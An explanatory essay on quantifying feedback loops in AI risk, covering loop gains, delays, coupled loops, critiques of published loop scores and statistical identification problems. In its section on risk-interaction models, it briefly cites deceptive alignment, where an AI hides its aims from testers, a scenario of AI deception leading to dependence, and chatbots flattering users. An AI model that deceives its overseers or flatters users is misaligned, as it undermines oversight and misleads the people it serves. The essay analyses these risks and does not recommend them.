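# Measuring the strength of feedback loops in AI risk

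## What does it mean to measure a feedback loop?

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a change in something leads to further change in that same thing. A reinforcing loop enlarges the original change, as when savings earn interest and the interest earns more interest. A balancing loop counteracts the original change, as when a room warms up and the thermostat turns the heating down.

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence rely on loops of both kinds. The best known comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". People now call this idea "recursive self-improvement", but METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found the term applied variously to any feedback from AI to AI development, to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth,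 and to AI development without people. Its researchers want to forecast capabilities, and the label helps little with that, so they ask how strong the feedback is.

### The loops in question

In the technical loop that gets the most attention, AI helps with the research that produces better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* traces the growth of this loop within the company, which makes the Claude models. Staff wrote the code themselves until 2023, pasted in short snippets from chatbots until 2025, and then began to hand over whole files to coding agents, which write and edit code on their own. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude was writing 80 percent of the company's code by 2026, up from under 5 percent before the preview release of its coding agent. The loop closes if that code helps to produce a better Claude, which then writes better code. The 80 percent does not measure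 the loop's strength, because a model could write most of a company's code and barely speed up the development of the next model if other parts of the work take most of the time.

In an economic feedback loop, a company with more chips can run more copies of its models and train better ones, so it earns more revenue and can buy more chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts the annual growth of the leading companies' computing power at about 3–4 times and of their revenue at about 4–5 times. The incentive to buy chips could get much larger, because a chip that costs $2 an hour to run might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour if it does a knowledge worker's job.

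Accidents can set off a balancing loop that runs through society. An AI system causes harm, the public grows worried, legislators pass rules, companies release systems more cautiously, and fewer harms follow. The EA Crux Project's *Feedback Loop & Cascade Model* lists this loop alongside the investment and research loops. Competition can create a reinforcing loop instead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts racing between developers among the things that make every other AI risk worse, because it creates pressure to release systems before anyone has tested them properly. When one company hurries, its rivals have a reason to hurry too, which puts more pressure on the first. Some loops may not involve people at all. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns of dangerous feedback among AI systems that adapt to one another. A simple case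 would be trading agents that each sell because the others are selling.

| Loop | How a change comes back | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Better models speed up research on algorithms, which yields better models | Reinforcing |
| Revenue and investment | Better models bring in money, which pays for more chips and larger models | Reinforcing |
| Chip technology | AI workers improve chips and chip factories, which makes room for more AI workers | Reinforcing |
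| Robots | Robots earn money and build factories, which produce more robots | Reinforcing |
| Data | Wider use and economic growth generate data, which improves models | Reinforcing |
| Model-written text | Models learn from text that earlier models wrote, errors included | Reinforcing |
| Competition | One developer's haste presses rivals to hurry, and theirs presses the first | Reinforcing |
| Interacting AI systems | Each system adapts to what the others do | Either |
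| Harder research | Each advance uses up an easy improvement, so the next takes more work | Balancing |
| Incidents and rules | Harm leads to concern and rules, which reduce further harm | Balancing |

We learn very little from knowing that a feedback loop exists. Almost any technology contributes something to its own improvement (people use computers to design computers), and most have not improved at a runaway pace.

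### From links to a gain

Measuring the strength of a feedback loop requires a number for each link in it. Economists use elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another, with other inputs held fixed. If 1 percent more computing power raises a company's revenue by 0.8 percent while its staff and data stay the same, the elasticity of revenue with respect to computing power is 0.8. Other inputs are held fixed because a company that buys chips usually hires people too, and its revenue growth then combines the effects of both.

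The loop gain is the change that returns after one trip round the loop, per unit of original change. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) draw AI development as a diagram of arrows and attach an elasticity to each arrow. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its gain. Their central loop starts from algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when less training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. Higher efficiency makes models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research effort raises efficiency again. With invented elasticities of 2, 0.5 and 0.6 for these links, the gain is 0.6, so a 1 percent improvement in efficiency comes back as a further 0.6 percent.

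A loop's strength is meaningful even for something like "capability", which has no natural unit, because the choice of scale affects the separate links but not their product. Suppose a new scoring scale doubles the percentage by which measured capability rises when algorithms improve. It also halves the extra research effort per percent of measured capability, so the product is unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this when they use a benchmark index as their measure. Because the separate links do depend on the scale, researchers should not combine links from studies that use different scales.

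Suppose now that something outside a loop raises a quantity by 10, and that the loop's gain is 0.5. The first trip returns 5, the second 2.5, the third 1.25, and the sum

10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …

settles at 20. Dividing the total change by the original change gives the amplification factor, here 2. For any gain between −1 and 1 the sum works out to

amplification factor = 1 / (1 − gain).

With a gain of −0.5, the returns alternate in sign, 10 − 5 + 2.5 − 1.25 and so on, and total about 6.7, so the balancing loop reduces the initial push by a third. (With a gain below −1, the loop would overcorrect, and each swing would be larger than the last.) With a gain of exactly 1, every trip returns the full 10 and the total has no limit. Above 1, each return is larger than the last. The formula still gives a factor of −2 for a gain of 1.5, but this result is meaningless because the sum is not finite.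 As the gain approaches 1 from below, the factor rises steeply, from 5 at a gain of 0.8 to 10 at 0.9, so a small error in the gain becomes a large error in the forecast.

### When the thing that returns is a speed

The sum above treats each return as a one-off step. In research, the returning effect is usually a faster rate of discovery, which keeps adding to the stock of knowledge for as long as it lasts. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask what happens to the flow of new improvements when the stock of algorithmic efficiency is 1 percent higher. If the flow rises by more than 1 percent, the growth rate increases even with a fixed number of human researchers and chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. If the flow rises by exactly 1 percent, growth is a steady exponential. If it rises by less, growth slows unless someone keeps adding researchers or chips.

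The stock affects the flow in two ways, and their strengths add. Earlier discoveries change how hard the next ones are to find, whoever is looking, and better algorithms improve AI researchers. If the first effect has an elasticity of 0.2 and the second 0.5, the total is 0.7, which is below the threshold.

Another way to describe the same system is to divide the second figure by one minus the first, which gives 0.5 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.625. This ratio behaves like the loop gain in the earlier arithmetic. If the outside inputs grow at a constant rate, AI's contribution multiplies the long-run growth of algorithmic efficiency by 1 / (1 − 0.625), or about 2.7. The ratio reaches 1 exactly when the sum of the two figures, here 0.7, does, so either can be used to tell whether progress sustains itself. But a reader who finds 0.7 in one publication and 0.625 in another could easily mistake them for rival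 estimates when they describe the same system.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same threshold using a "reproduction number", similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number is the strength with which better AI raises later research productivity, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. A small improvement sets off larger ones in later generations of models if the number is above 1, and its effects fade if the number is below 1.

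Fading effects can still add up to a lot. In Burtsev's simulation with no feedback, AI takes 24 years to reach a level that stands for general human-like competence and 96 years to reach one that stands for superintelligence. Feedback that stays below the threshold throughout cuts these to about 21 and 74 years. Burtsev chose the parameters for illustration and the dates are not forecasts, but the comparison does show why "below 1" should not be read as "negligible". (Cunningham and colleagues' own rough calibration puts the AI research loop below 1, and strengthening.)

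### Delay

To predict when a loop's effects will arrive, we need to know how long each trip round it takes as well as its gain. With a gain of 0.5, the push of 10 grows to 19.4 after four trips, nearly its full effect. Those four trips take four months if each lasts a month, but eight years if each involves building a chip factory and lasts two years.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "generation time" for the time one trip around the loop takes, and considers it neglected. Ord illustrates it with the howl of a microphone placed too near its speaker. The sound rises in steps because each round has to travel down the wire and back through the air, though the rise seems smooth. If the microphone and speaker were 30 metres apart, each step would last about a tenth of a second. In AI the steps can last months or years, so a model that treats the feedback as continuous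 may be badly wrong.

Above the threshold, Burtsev's formula limits the growth rate of a self-amplifying improvement to at most the natural logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the delay, however much money and effort go into research. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of half a year, the effect of an improvement doubles every 1.9 years at the fastest. With the same reproduction number and a delay of five weeks, it could double in under five months.

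Ord's more drastic conclusion is that a minimum time for each trip around the loop would prevent growth from reaching infinity at a finite date, which standard economic models predict whenever the feedback exceeds the threshold. In a toy case where AI researchers run on the chips they improve, the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings occur by the end of year four. This is possible only because the trips keep getting shorter without limit. If designing, training and checking a successor always takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many trips fit into four years, and capability stays finite however much each trip adds. This is only limited reassurance, because growth could still be faster than any exponential.

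Delay also makes loops hard to see. Burtsev points out that progress in a system that has just crossed the threshold looks ordinary at first. Heavy spending can produce very fast progress even when the loop is weak, so a steep line on a benchmark chart is poor evidence for or against a strong loop.

### Gains that change

Elasticities are local. They describe the response to a small change from where things stand, and the response may differ further on.

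Suppose training a model involves two processes with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. At the start, a 1 percent improvement in that process's efficiency raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 percent. Once the process is nine times as efficient as it was, it accounts for a tenth of the total cost, and the same 1 percent improvement yields only 0.1 percent. Even if AI made the process free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" in cases like this, where the loop's gain exceeds 1 for a while and then drops as the unimproved process makes up most of the cost. Hard ceilings have a similar effect. For example, low-level chip code that already runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency.

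Gains can also rise, for instance when AI takes over parts of research that used to wait for people. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the reproduction number climbs a little above 1, falls back below 1 well before AI reaches the general-competence level, and stays there. AI still reaches that level after about 13 years instead of 24, because the progress made during the spurt is kept. An estimate of the gain for 2026 therefore applies only to that year, and a forecaster needs to know whether the gain is rising or falling at least as much as its value.

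### Loops that feed each other

The loops in the table share parts, although we have treated each one separately so far. Better models raise revenue, revenue pays for chips for experiments, and experiments improve models.

Suppose algorithmic progress (A) and investment (B) each feed themselves with strength 0.6 and each other with strength 0.3. Without the cross links, a push of 10 to A would grow to 25. With them, the first round adds 6 to A and 3 to B, for a total of 9, and each later round adds 0.9 times as much as the one before. The final sum is 100, about 57 in A and 43 in B, which is the same total that a single loop with a gain of 0.9 would produce.

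If the cross links rise to 0.45, the push of 10 returns 6 to A and 4.5 to B, a total of 10.5, and the next round returns about 11. The joint gain is 1.05, so the total grows without limit, even though each quantity still feeds itself with a strength of only 0.6. Someone who measured the two loops separately, even perfectly, would judge both safe and miss this growth.

The joint gain is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, or square grid, formed by the four strengths. It is the factor by which the whole pattern grows or shrinks each round once the ratio between the two quantities has settled. If both quantities have the same self-feeding strength, the joint gain equals that strength plus the square root of the product of the two cross links. The cross links therefore affect the joint gain only if influence runs in both directions. If A feeds B but B does not feed A, the product is zero and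 the joint gain stays at 0.6.

Economists have begun to apply this to AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* derives a condition for explosive growth that includes both a technological loop between fields of research and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Burtsev applies the same mathematics to rival developers. In one simulation, three developers are each below the threshold, but they learn so much from one another that the group is above it. This open group moves from the general-competence level to the superintelligence level in 2.8 years. Three closed laboratories take 6.1 years, even though one of them starts at the threshold on its own and Burtsev assumed 20 percent less research effort in the open group. The inputs are again invented, but the results make it hard to defend the habit of asking whether any single company has reached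 "takeoff".

### What turns on the numbers

Forecasters disagree about how long any transition to much more powerful AI would take. 80,000 Hours describes two camps. One expects the algorithmic loop to dominate and compress the main jump into 3–12 months. The other expects that loop to contribute little, with chips and robots driving a change spread over 5–20 years. Much of the disagreement is about the loops' gains and delays, so measuring them could narrow it. According to METR, the most uncertain link is how much a rise in model capability speeds up algorithmic progress.

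The policy questions are at least as sensitive. Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, though the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American, doubts that the company means it. Ord lists milder options, including speed limits on monthly capability growth and enforced pauses at set capability levels. Such measures would affect different parts of the calculation. In Burtsev's basic model, reducing research effort slows progress but doesn't change the threshold. Requiring a review before one model is allowed to help build the next lengthens the delay, and limiting the flow of techniques between companies weakens the cross links.

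Feedback amplifies restraint as much as progress. If a rule directly removes 1 unit of progress, the total reduction after feedback is about 1.4 units with a gain of 0.3 and 10 units with a gain of 0.9. In the incident loop, delay is also a problem. If a law takes three years to follow an accident and a new generation of models arrives every six months, the models in use when the law arrives will be six generations newer than the one that prompted it.

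## Where do published loop strengths come from?

Most published figures for the strength of loops among AI risks are judgements, and a language model wrote some of the most specific ones. The *Feedback Loop & Cascade Model*, which the EA Crux Project published in its Longterm Wiki, scores the investment loop at 0.60, the automation of AI research at 0.50 and the loop from accidents to regulation at 0.30. It also describes reinforcing loops as 2–3 times stronger than balancing ones in one place and 3–4 times stronger in another.

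Gooen, the forecasting researcher who runs the wiki, says that Claude writes the pages and estimates many of the percentages and grades on them. Gooen warns that an uncited number "might well be a guess by Claude" and recommends being a bit paranoid about specifics. Some of the wiki's figures can be traced to a source. When a reader raised a figure of 36 percent for the share of wealthy donors who had kept a pledge to give away half their fortunes, Gooen traced it to a report that counted 8 such donors among 22 who had died. Readers can check that figure by recounting the donors, but a loop score of 0.60 has no comparable count behind it.

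### What a score of 0.60 might mean

The scores look like loop gains. If they are, the amplification factors are 2.5 for investment, 2 for research automation and about 0.8 for regulation, which would have a gain of −0.30. But a number between 0 and 1 could also be the elasticity of a single link, the probability that the loop operates, or a rating of the loop's importance. If the scores are ratings, 0.60 ranks above 0.30 but does not mean twice as important, and arithmetic on the scores is meaningless.

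The scores also leave out delays, and including them can change which loop ranks higher. If one trip around the loop takes two years for investment and six months for research, a push of 10 returns 9.4 through the research loop in the first two years and 6 through the investment loop, even though investment has the higher score.

The comparison between reinforcing and balancing loops is even less reliable. The three scores give ratios of 2 and about 1.7, so a factor of 3–4 must come from somewhere else. Ratios also don't reliably show which loop matters. If all three loops acted on the same quantity with the same delay, their gains would add up to 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, for an amplification factor of 5. Without the regulation loop, which has the lowest score, the sum would be 1.1 and growth would have no limit. Weakening that loop from 0.3 to 0.2 would double the amplification factor to 10.

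The wiki's model of media and policy has more recognisable units. It puts the lag at 6–18 months and estimates that about 6 percent of coverage becomes lasting concern. Researchers could test the lag by dating accidents and the rules that followed, once they had agreed whether it ends when a legislator introduces a bill or when the law takes effect. The 6 percent is harder to test, because it might be a share of news stories, of accidents, or of people alarmed in the first week who still are a year later. Small percentages like this are also very sensitive to changes in the underlying guesses if they come from multiplying guesses along a chain. Four stages that each pass on half of what reaches them leave 6 percent at the end, but if each stage passes on 60 percent, 13 percent is left.

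### Factors that multiply risks

The Longterm Wiki's *AI Risk Interaction Network Model* gives much larger numbers. It treats racing between developers as a hub that enables eight other risks and amplifies the technical ones 2–5 times. For deceptive alignment, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people testing it, the factor is 3–5. The model also attributes about 70 percent of current AI risk to interactions between risks.

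These factors can't multiply probabilities, since five times a 30 percent chance is 150 percent. They could multiply odds, in which case 30 percent would become 68 percent. For the factor of 3–5, the page cites "MIRI Technical Reports", the collected output of a research institute, without naming a report. The page's list of sources is empty, and its quantitative section was still on the to-do list in December 2025. The page calls the amplification "documented" but also lists "quantified amplification factors" among the critical gaps in knowledge.

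Some of the page's arithmetic is also wrong. In the scenario it rates as most likely, racing leads to AI systems with goals of their own, then to deception, then to dependence on those systems, and finally to democratic breakdown. The page correctly gives 3.8 percent as the product of the five stages' conditional probabilities (80, 50, 40, 60 and 40 percent). It gives 0.4 percent as the probability if the stages were independent, and so an amplification factor of 9.5. But the independent probabilities it lists (80, 30, 20, 15 and 5 percent) multiply to 0.036 percent, which would make the factor about 107. In another scenario, the five listed probabilities multiply to 3.6 percent, but the page gives 7.1 percent.

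The baseline has a deeper problem. If racing has an 80 percent chance of continuing, and AI systems have a 50 percent chance of developing goals of their own if it does, the overall chance of such goals is at least 40 percent, but the page gives 30 percent. The 30 percent may be the chance if racing stops, but then it makes no sense to multiply it by the chance that racing continues.

The page also estimates a spiral in which chatbots flatter their users, the users' expertise decays, and they rely on chatbots more. Its amplification factors for successive three-year cycles are 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and more than 5, which are the powers of 1.5. The whole series therefore comes from one guess and the assumption that every cycle enlarges the total by half. If the first cycle instead returned half of the original change, the second returned half of that, and so on, the series would still start at 1.5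 but would continue with 1.75 and 1.875 and never pass 2. The spiral grows without limit only under the first assumption, and the initial figure of 1.5 fits both.

### Maps with arrows only

Other researchers describe feedback loops without estimating their strength. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) describe a cycle in which concentrated power weakens regulation, weak regulation leaves companies to follow the market, market pressure rewards secrecy, and secrecy makes everyone more dependent on the few developers who understand the systems. They built this framework from a literature review and illustrated it with six expert interviews, which they explicitly do not treat as primary evidence.

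Some of the links are supported by examples. The example given for the link from power to regulation is the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, which diluted the European Parliament's stronger environmental provisions. This makes the link believable, but one example can't show how much regulation weakens for a given rise in the concentration of power. The discussion of rebound effects, where efficiency gains lead to more use, comes closer to giving a quantity. Meta found that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, partly because the gains encouraged new uses. To calculate the strength of this effect, someone would have to estimate how much demand would have risen without the gains.

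Leaving out numbers avoids false precision, but policy conclusions can still depend on unstated ones. Schön and colleagues argue that the cycle explains why isolated measures, such as voluntary commitments, fail. A reinforcing loop doesn't imply this. Suppose each of the four links has a strength of 0.8. The gain is then 0.41 and the amplification factor 1.7. A measure that halved any one link would halve the gain and lower the factor to about 1.3, removing most of the amplification the loop adds. Voluntary commitments may well fail, but that would be because they barely change the link they target, which is a claim about the size of their effect.

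A group that modelled the path to a possible pause in AI development in 2026 drew maps that connect capability, public harm, grievance and regulation without measured strengths. The simulation behind the maps uses system dynamics, a method that tracks how quantities build up and decline over time, and it requires a value for every link. The group put everything on a scale from 0 to 1, let users change many of the settings, and revised the model's logic whenever the results looked implausible. Revising it this way is sensible for finding mistakes in a diagram, but it also means that plausible results are no evidence for the chosen strengths, because the group had already discarded the versions that gave implausible ones.

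The most useful result from this work depends little on the chosen values. Suppose AI capacity is ahead of whatever limits it, and both grow in proportion to the gap between them. If capacity adds 30 percent of the gap each year and the limits add 20 percent, the gap widens and capacity grows exponentially. If both add 30 percent, the gap stays constant and capacity grows linearly. If the limits add 40 percent, the gap closes and capacity levels off. The starting level and overall speed affect only the timing and how high capacity gets. We can't use the model to find out which case we are in, but it shows which two rates someone would have to measure.

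### Is a written guess better than none?

The usual defence of invented numbers is that people must make a guess definite before they can calculate with it, and doing so exposes hidden assumptions and disagreements. The group behind the pause model kept adding to its list of known unknowns as it worked.

The first half of this defence holds up fairly well. Anyone with a calculator can find the mistakes in the interaction network, because its inputs are there to multiply, whereas a map of arrows would have concealed the same confusion about baselines. The claim about disagreement is weaker. Two people who write 0.6 and 0.3 for the investment loop disagree only if they mean the same thing by it, and a wiki written by one language model doesn't record anyone's disagreement anyway. The published figures would need to become claims more like these:

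| Published figure | A version definite enough to be wrong |
|---|---|
| Investment, 0.60 | A 1 percent more capable model earns enough extra money for chips to make its successor a further 0.6 percent more capable |
| Research automation, 0.50 | A 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency leads, through AI's own research work, to a further 0.5 percent |
| Accidents and regulation, 0.30 | A 1 percent rise in harm leads to rules that cut later harm by 0.3 percent |
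| Lag, 6–18 months | Most rules take effect 6–18 months after the accident that prompted them |
| Lasting concern, 6 percent | Of every 100 people whom a story alarms, 6 are still alarmed a year later |
| Racing, 2–5 times | The odds that a developer releases a system with a serious undetected flaw are 2–5 times higher when a rival is close behind |

A single value also hides the uncertainty in the estimate. If the investment gain is 0.6 give or take 0.2, the amplification factor lies between 1.7 and 5. Ranges that wide would not support prioritizing investment over research automation, though a reader who sees only 0.60 for investment and 0.50 for research automation might do so.

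### Structured expert judgement

Risk analysts in other fields have long had to work with quantities that nobody can measure directly, and they have developed stricter ways of asking for guesses. In structured expert judgement, the organisers define each quantity so that a measurement could in principle settle it, and they ask for a range as well as a best estimate. In the version developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, they also test the experts on questions whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. If an expert gives 20 ranges, each with a supposed 90 percent chance of containing the true value, about 18 of them should contain it. An expert with 17 ranges that do gets far more weight than one with 9, and among experts who do well on this test, those with narrower ranges get more weight.

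Large expert surveys on AI risk have mostly asked about the risks one at a time. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 Delphi study, experts assessed 24 risks and judged each more than 5 percent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. (In a Delphi study, experts see the group's answers and can revise their own.) MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* plots expert ratings of severity and likelihood for 24 risks, with and without mitigation. Ratings like these describe the boxes in a causal map but not the arrows between them, and a map of 24 risks can have up to 552 arrows.

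METR (2025) asked forecasters about one arrow, the effect of automated AI research on the speed of AI progress. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, it surveyed 8 people with expertise in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions. They estimated the chance that this automation would make progress at least three times as fast. Progress would count as three times as fast if, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" grew by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase.

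The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. The medians rose to 20.5 and 18 percent on the assumption that AI systems outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. METR concluded that seeing whether AI reaches this level would resolve most of the disagreement. Oddly, the experts' median hardly moved. They may have expected AI to reach that level anyway, or the result may be due to chance, since there were only eight of them.

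The survey also covered the next link, from faster progress to extreme events such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The median probability for these events was above 18 percent among experts and below 0.5 percent among superforecasters. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close this gap, but it raised the estimated risk by a similar proportion in both groups. The groups therefore roughly agreed on how much acceleration multiplies the risk, which is what a loop calculation needs, despite their very different starting estimates.

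METR calls the results only suggestive, and some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently. The answers also don't determine a loop strength. A 20 percent chance of at least a threefold acceleration is compatible with a most likely speed-up of 1.2 times or 2.5 times. If AI can do a month of research, there will probably also be more chips and investment, so a forecast that assumes such AI includes their effects too. To isolate AI's effect, the organisers could ask for a range for how much faster algorithms would improve if AI did 10 percent more research work with the same staff and chips.

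Researchers are starting to check forecasters against questions with known answers. The full write-up of METR's pilot compares people's forecasts with their accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a panel that answered questions about AI improving AI in November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, though a commenter pointed out that this was 5 problems out of 15, so each problem is worth almost 7 points. The Institute plans to find out which panellists were most accurate and what they believe about other topics.

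A carefully worded question can still be unclear. After the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented the panel's first results, critics noticed that one question asked people to predict how others would later judge the speed of AI progress, which differs from giving the probability of a particular speed. The Institute revised its report.

The panel's questions on programming scores, company valuations and data centres are about levels, so the forecasts can eventually be checked against observed values. Estimates of a link's strength can't be checked this way, because nobody observes an elasticity directly. Accurate benchmark forecasts may be weak evidence that someone judges feedback well, and organisers can test that judgement only on links that somebody has already measured.

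## Why do ordinary data mislead about loops?

In a feedback loop, each quantity causes the other, which economists call simultaneity, so data on how the two move together don't isolate the strength of either link. If AI capability has tended to rise 0.8 percent whenever research effort rose 1 percent, then 0.8 is a fair estimate of effort's effect on capability, provided capability does not affect effort in return. In a loop it does, so the 0.8 mixes the two effects, and more data of the same kind only give a more precise estimate of the mixture.

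### Two equations

Let y be the percentage by which capability is above or below its trend, and let x be the same for research effort. Effort raises capability with strength a, and capability raises effort with strength b:

y = ax + u

x = by + v

Here u is everything else that affects capability, such as a lucky discovery, and v is everything else that affects effort, such as an unusually large funding round. Suppose u and v are independent and have the same variance, s. The true loop gain is ab.

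The usual way to estimate a is to regress y on x, which means fitting the straight line that best predicts y from x. The slope of that line is the covariance of x and y (how much they move together) divided by the variance of x. To find both, put each equation into the other and solve:

y = (u + av) / (1 − ab)

x = (v + bu) / (1 − ab)

The trouble comes from the bu in the second line. A lucky discovery raises capability and, through the loop, raises effort as well, so some of the luck looks like an effect of effort. Since u and v are independent, the covariance is (a + b)s / (1 − ab)² and the variance of x is (1 + b²)s / (1 − ab)². Dividing one by the other gives

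slope of y on x = (a + b) / (1 + b²).

If b is 0, the slope of y on x is a, the true effect of x on y. If a and b are both 0.5, that slope is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, and the slope of x on y, which is (a + b) / (1 + a²), is also 0.8. Multiplying the two slopes gives a gain of 0.64 and an amplification factor of 2.8, but the true values are 0.25 and 1.33.

| a | b | True gain | True factor | Slope of y on x | Slope of x on y | Estimated gain | Estimated factor |
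|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.3 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 91 |

The product of the two slopes equals the squared correlation between x and y, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Someone who uses this method will never find a balancing loop or a gain above 1, even when one exists, and will find a weak reinforcing loop where there is none (the second row).

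Better statistical methods can't solve this problem, because very different loops can produce the same data. In the first row, x and y have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. The figures would be the same if effort raised capability with a strength of 0.8 and capability had no effect on effort, as long as u and v followed bell curves of suitable widths. They would also be the same with strengths of 0.9 and −0.36, which make a balancing loop with a gain of −0.32. The data supply three numbers (two variances and a covariance), but there are four unknowns (a, b and the variances of u and v). Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, separates such problems from ordinary sampling error by asking what a researcher could conclude from an unlimited sample. In this case, even an unlimited sample would not show whether the gain is positive or negative.

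Knowing how much u and v vary can help. If v varied a hundred times as much as u, the slope of y on x would be 0.504, almost exactly the true 0.5. Large swings in effort that are not caused by capability therefore make the link measurable, and most remedies depend on finding or creating such swings.

### Loops that hide themselves

The third row of the table has a balancing loop and a correlation of zero. A house with a good thermostat is similar. The heating goes up and down with the weather while the indoor temperature hardly moves, so anyone with records of only the heating and the indoor temperature might conclude that the boiler does nothing. The heating would correlate closely with the outdoor temperature, which it does not affect.

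The zero in the table depends on a and b being the same size. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) shows that control systems produce the same pattern even when their parameters change. In these systems, strongly linked variables show correlations indistinguishable from zero, while variables with no direct link can show very high ones. Many methods for inferring causes from data assume that causally linked variables are correlated, and Kennaway concludes that none of these methods applies to such systems.

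*The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation* reproduces a passage in which Milton Friedman compares American monetary policy to a thermostat. He argued that from about 1985 the Federal Reserve adjusted the money supply to offset changes in output and in how fast money changes hands. Inflation steadied and its correlation with money growth disappeared, even though, in his view, money kept inflation steady.

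The same could happen with AI safeguards. If developers strengthened them exactly in step with the danger of each new model, harm would stay flat, and a chart of harm against safeguard strength would show no relation. Someone could wrongly conclude from the chart that the safeguards are useless, because it would look the same if they were useless and the models had never become more dangerous.

### When everyone moves together

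Competition between developers raises what Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, calls the reflection problem. Members of a group may behave alike because they influence each other, or because they resemble each other or face the same circumstances. Someone who observes only their behavior cannot tell which, just as someone who knew nothing about mirrors could not tell whether a person or their reflection was causing the other to move.

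Suppose a surge of investment gives every developer a reason to hurry, and the average testing period before release falls from 12 weeks to 8. Each developer may have cut 4 weeks regardless of what the others did. Or the surge may have led each to cut only 2 weeks, and each then cut another half week for every week that the others cut on average. The total is again 4 weeks, because 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4. The difference matters to regulators because a rule that directly restored one week of testing everywhere would increase testing by one week in the first case and two in the second.

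Manski found that researchers cannot infer how a group's behaviour influences its members unless they already know who belongs to whose reference group. An AI company might watch every leading developer, only those in its own country, or only whichever is ahead. Researchers who picked the group by looking at which companies moved together would be assuming the influence they were trying to measure. Even when researchers know the groups, their ability to infer influence depends heavily on how the characteristics that define a group relate to the factors that directly affect behaviour. If the group is "companies with the newest chips", and new chips also speed up releases, it is hard to tell imitation from the effect of the chips.

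### Systems that nobody can switch off

Control engineers often have to study a factory or a heating system while its controller is running, because turning the controller off would cost too much. Suppose the temperature in the next minute, measured as a deviation from the target, is p times the present temperature plus q times the heating. If the controller always sets the heating to −0.5 times the temperature, the next temperature is (p − 0.5q) times the present one. With p = 0.9 and q = 1, each reading is 0.4 times the one before. The readings would be the same with p = 0.4 and q = 0, where the heating has no effect, or with p = 1.4 and q = 2, where the temperature would move further and further from the target without the controller.

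Engee's *Closed-loop identification*, part of the documentation for simulation software, tests a noisy version of this system with p = 0.9 and q = 1. Three estimation methods give equally terrible results with 80 observations and with 8,000. Adding a regular wave from outside the loop to the controller's output makes two of the methods work well, and adding strong random noise makes all three work. When the feedback is stronger and the outside signal is weak, all three do badly again.

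A large sample can make a wrong answer look certain. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) gives students 10,000 measurements from a system under feedback. One standard method produces a peak in the estimated response that the real system doesn't have, with a narrow uncertainty band around it. The peak comes from the noise, which the feedback carries back into the input.

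*Identification of processes in closed loop*, by Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, showed in the 1970s that prediction-error methods, which choose the model that best forecasts each next observation, give correct estimates in a number of cases despite feedback. It also showed that feedback doesn't always reduce accuracy. But these methods need data with enough variation and a good description of the disturbances. In the Linköping exercise, a model with the right structure for the system but no model of the noise came out very different from the truth, and adding the right noise structure brought it very close. Using these methods for AI would require knowing how discoveries, funding and chip supplies fluctuate when the loop is not driving them.

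### Everything rises at once

The two-equation example assumed that capability and effort had enough independent variation around their trends for us to measure. But AI data consist mostly of the trends. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at leading companies grew by a factor of 2–3 per year, the total stock of AI chips by about 3.3, and training compute by 4–5. Any two quantities that grow this steadily correlate almost perfectly, even if neither affects the other.

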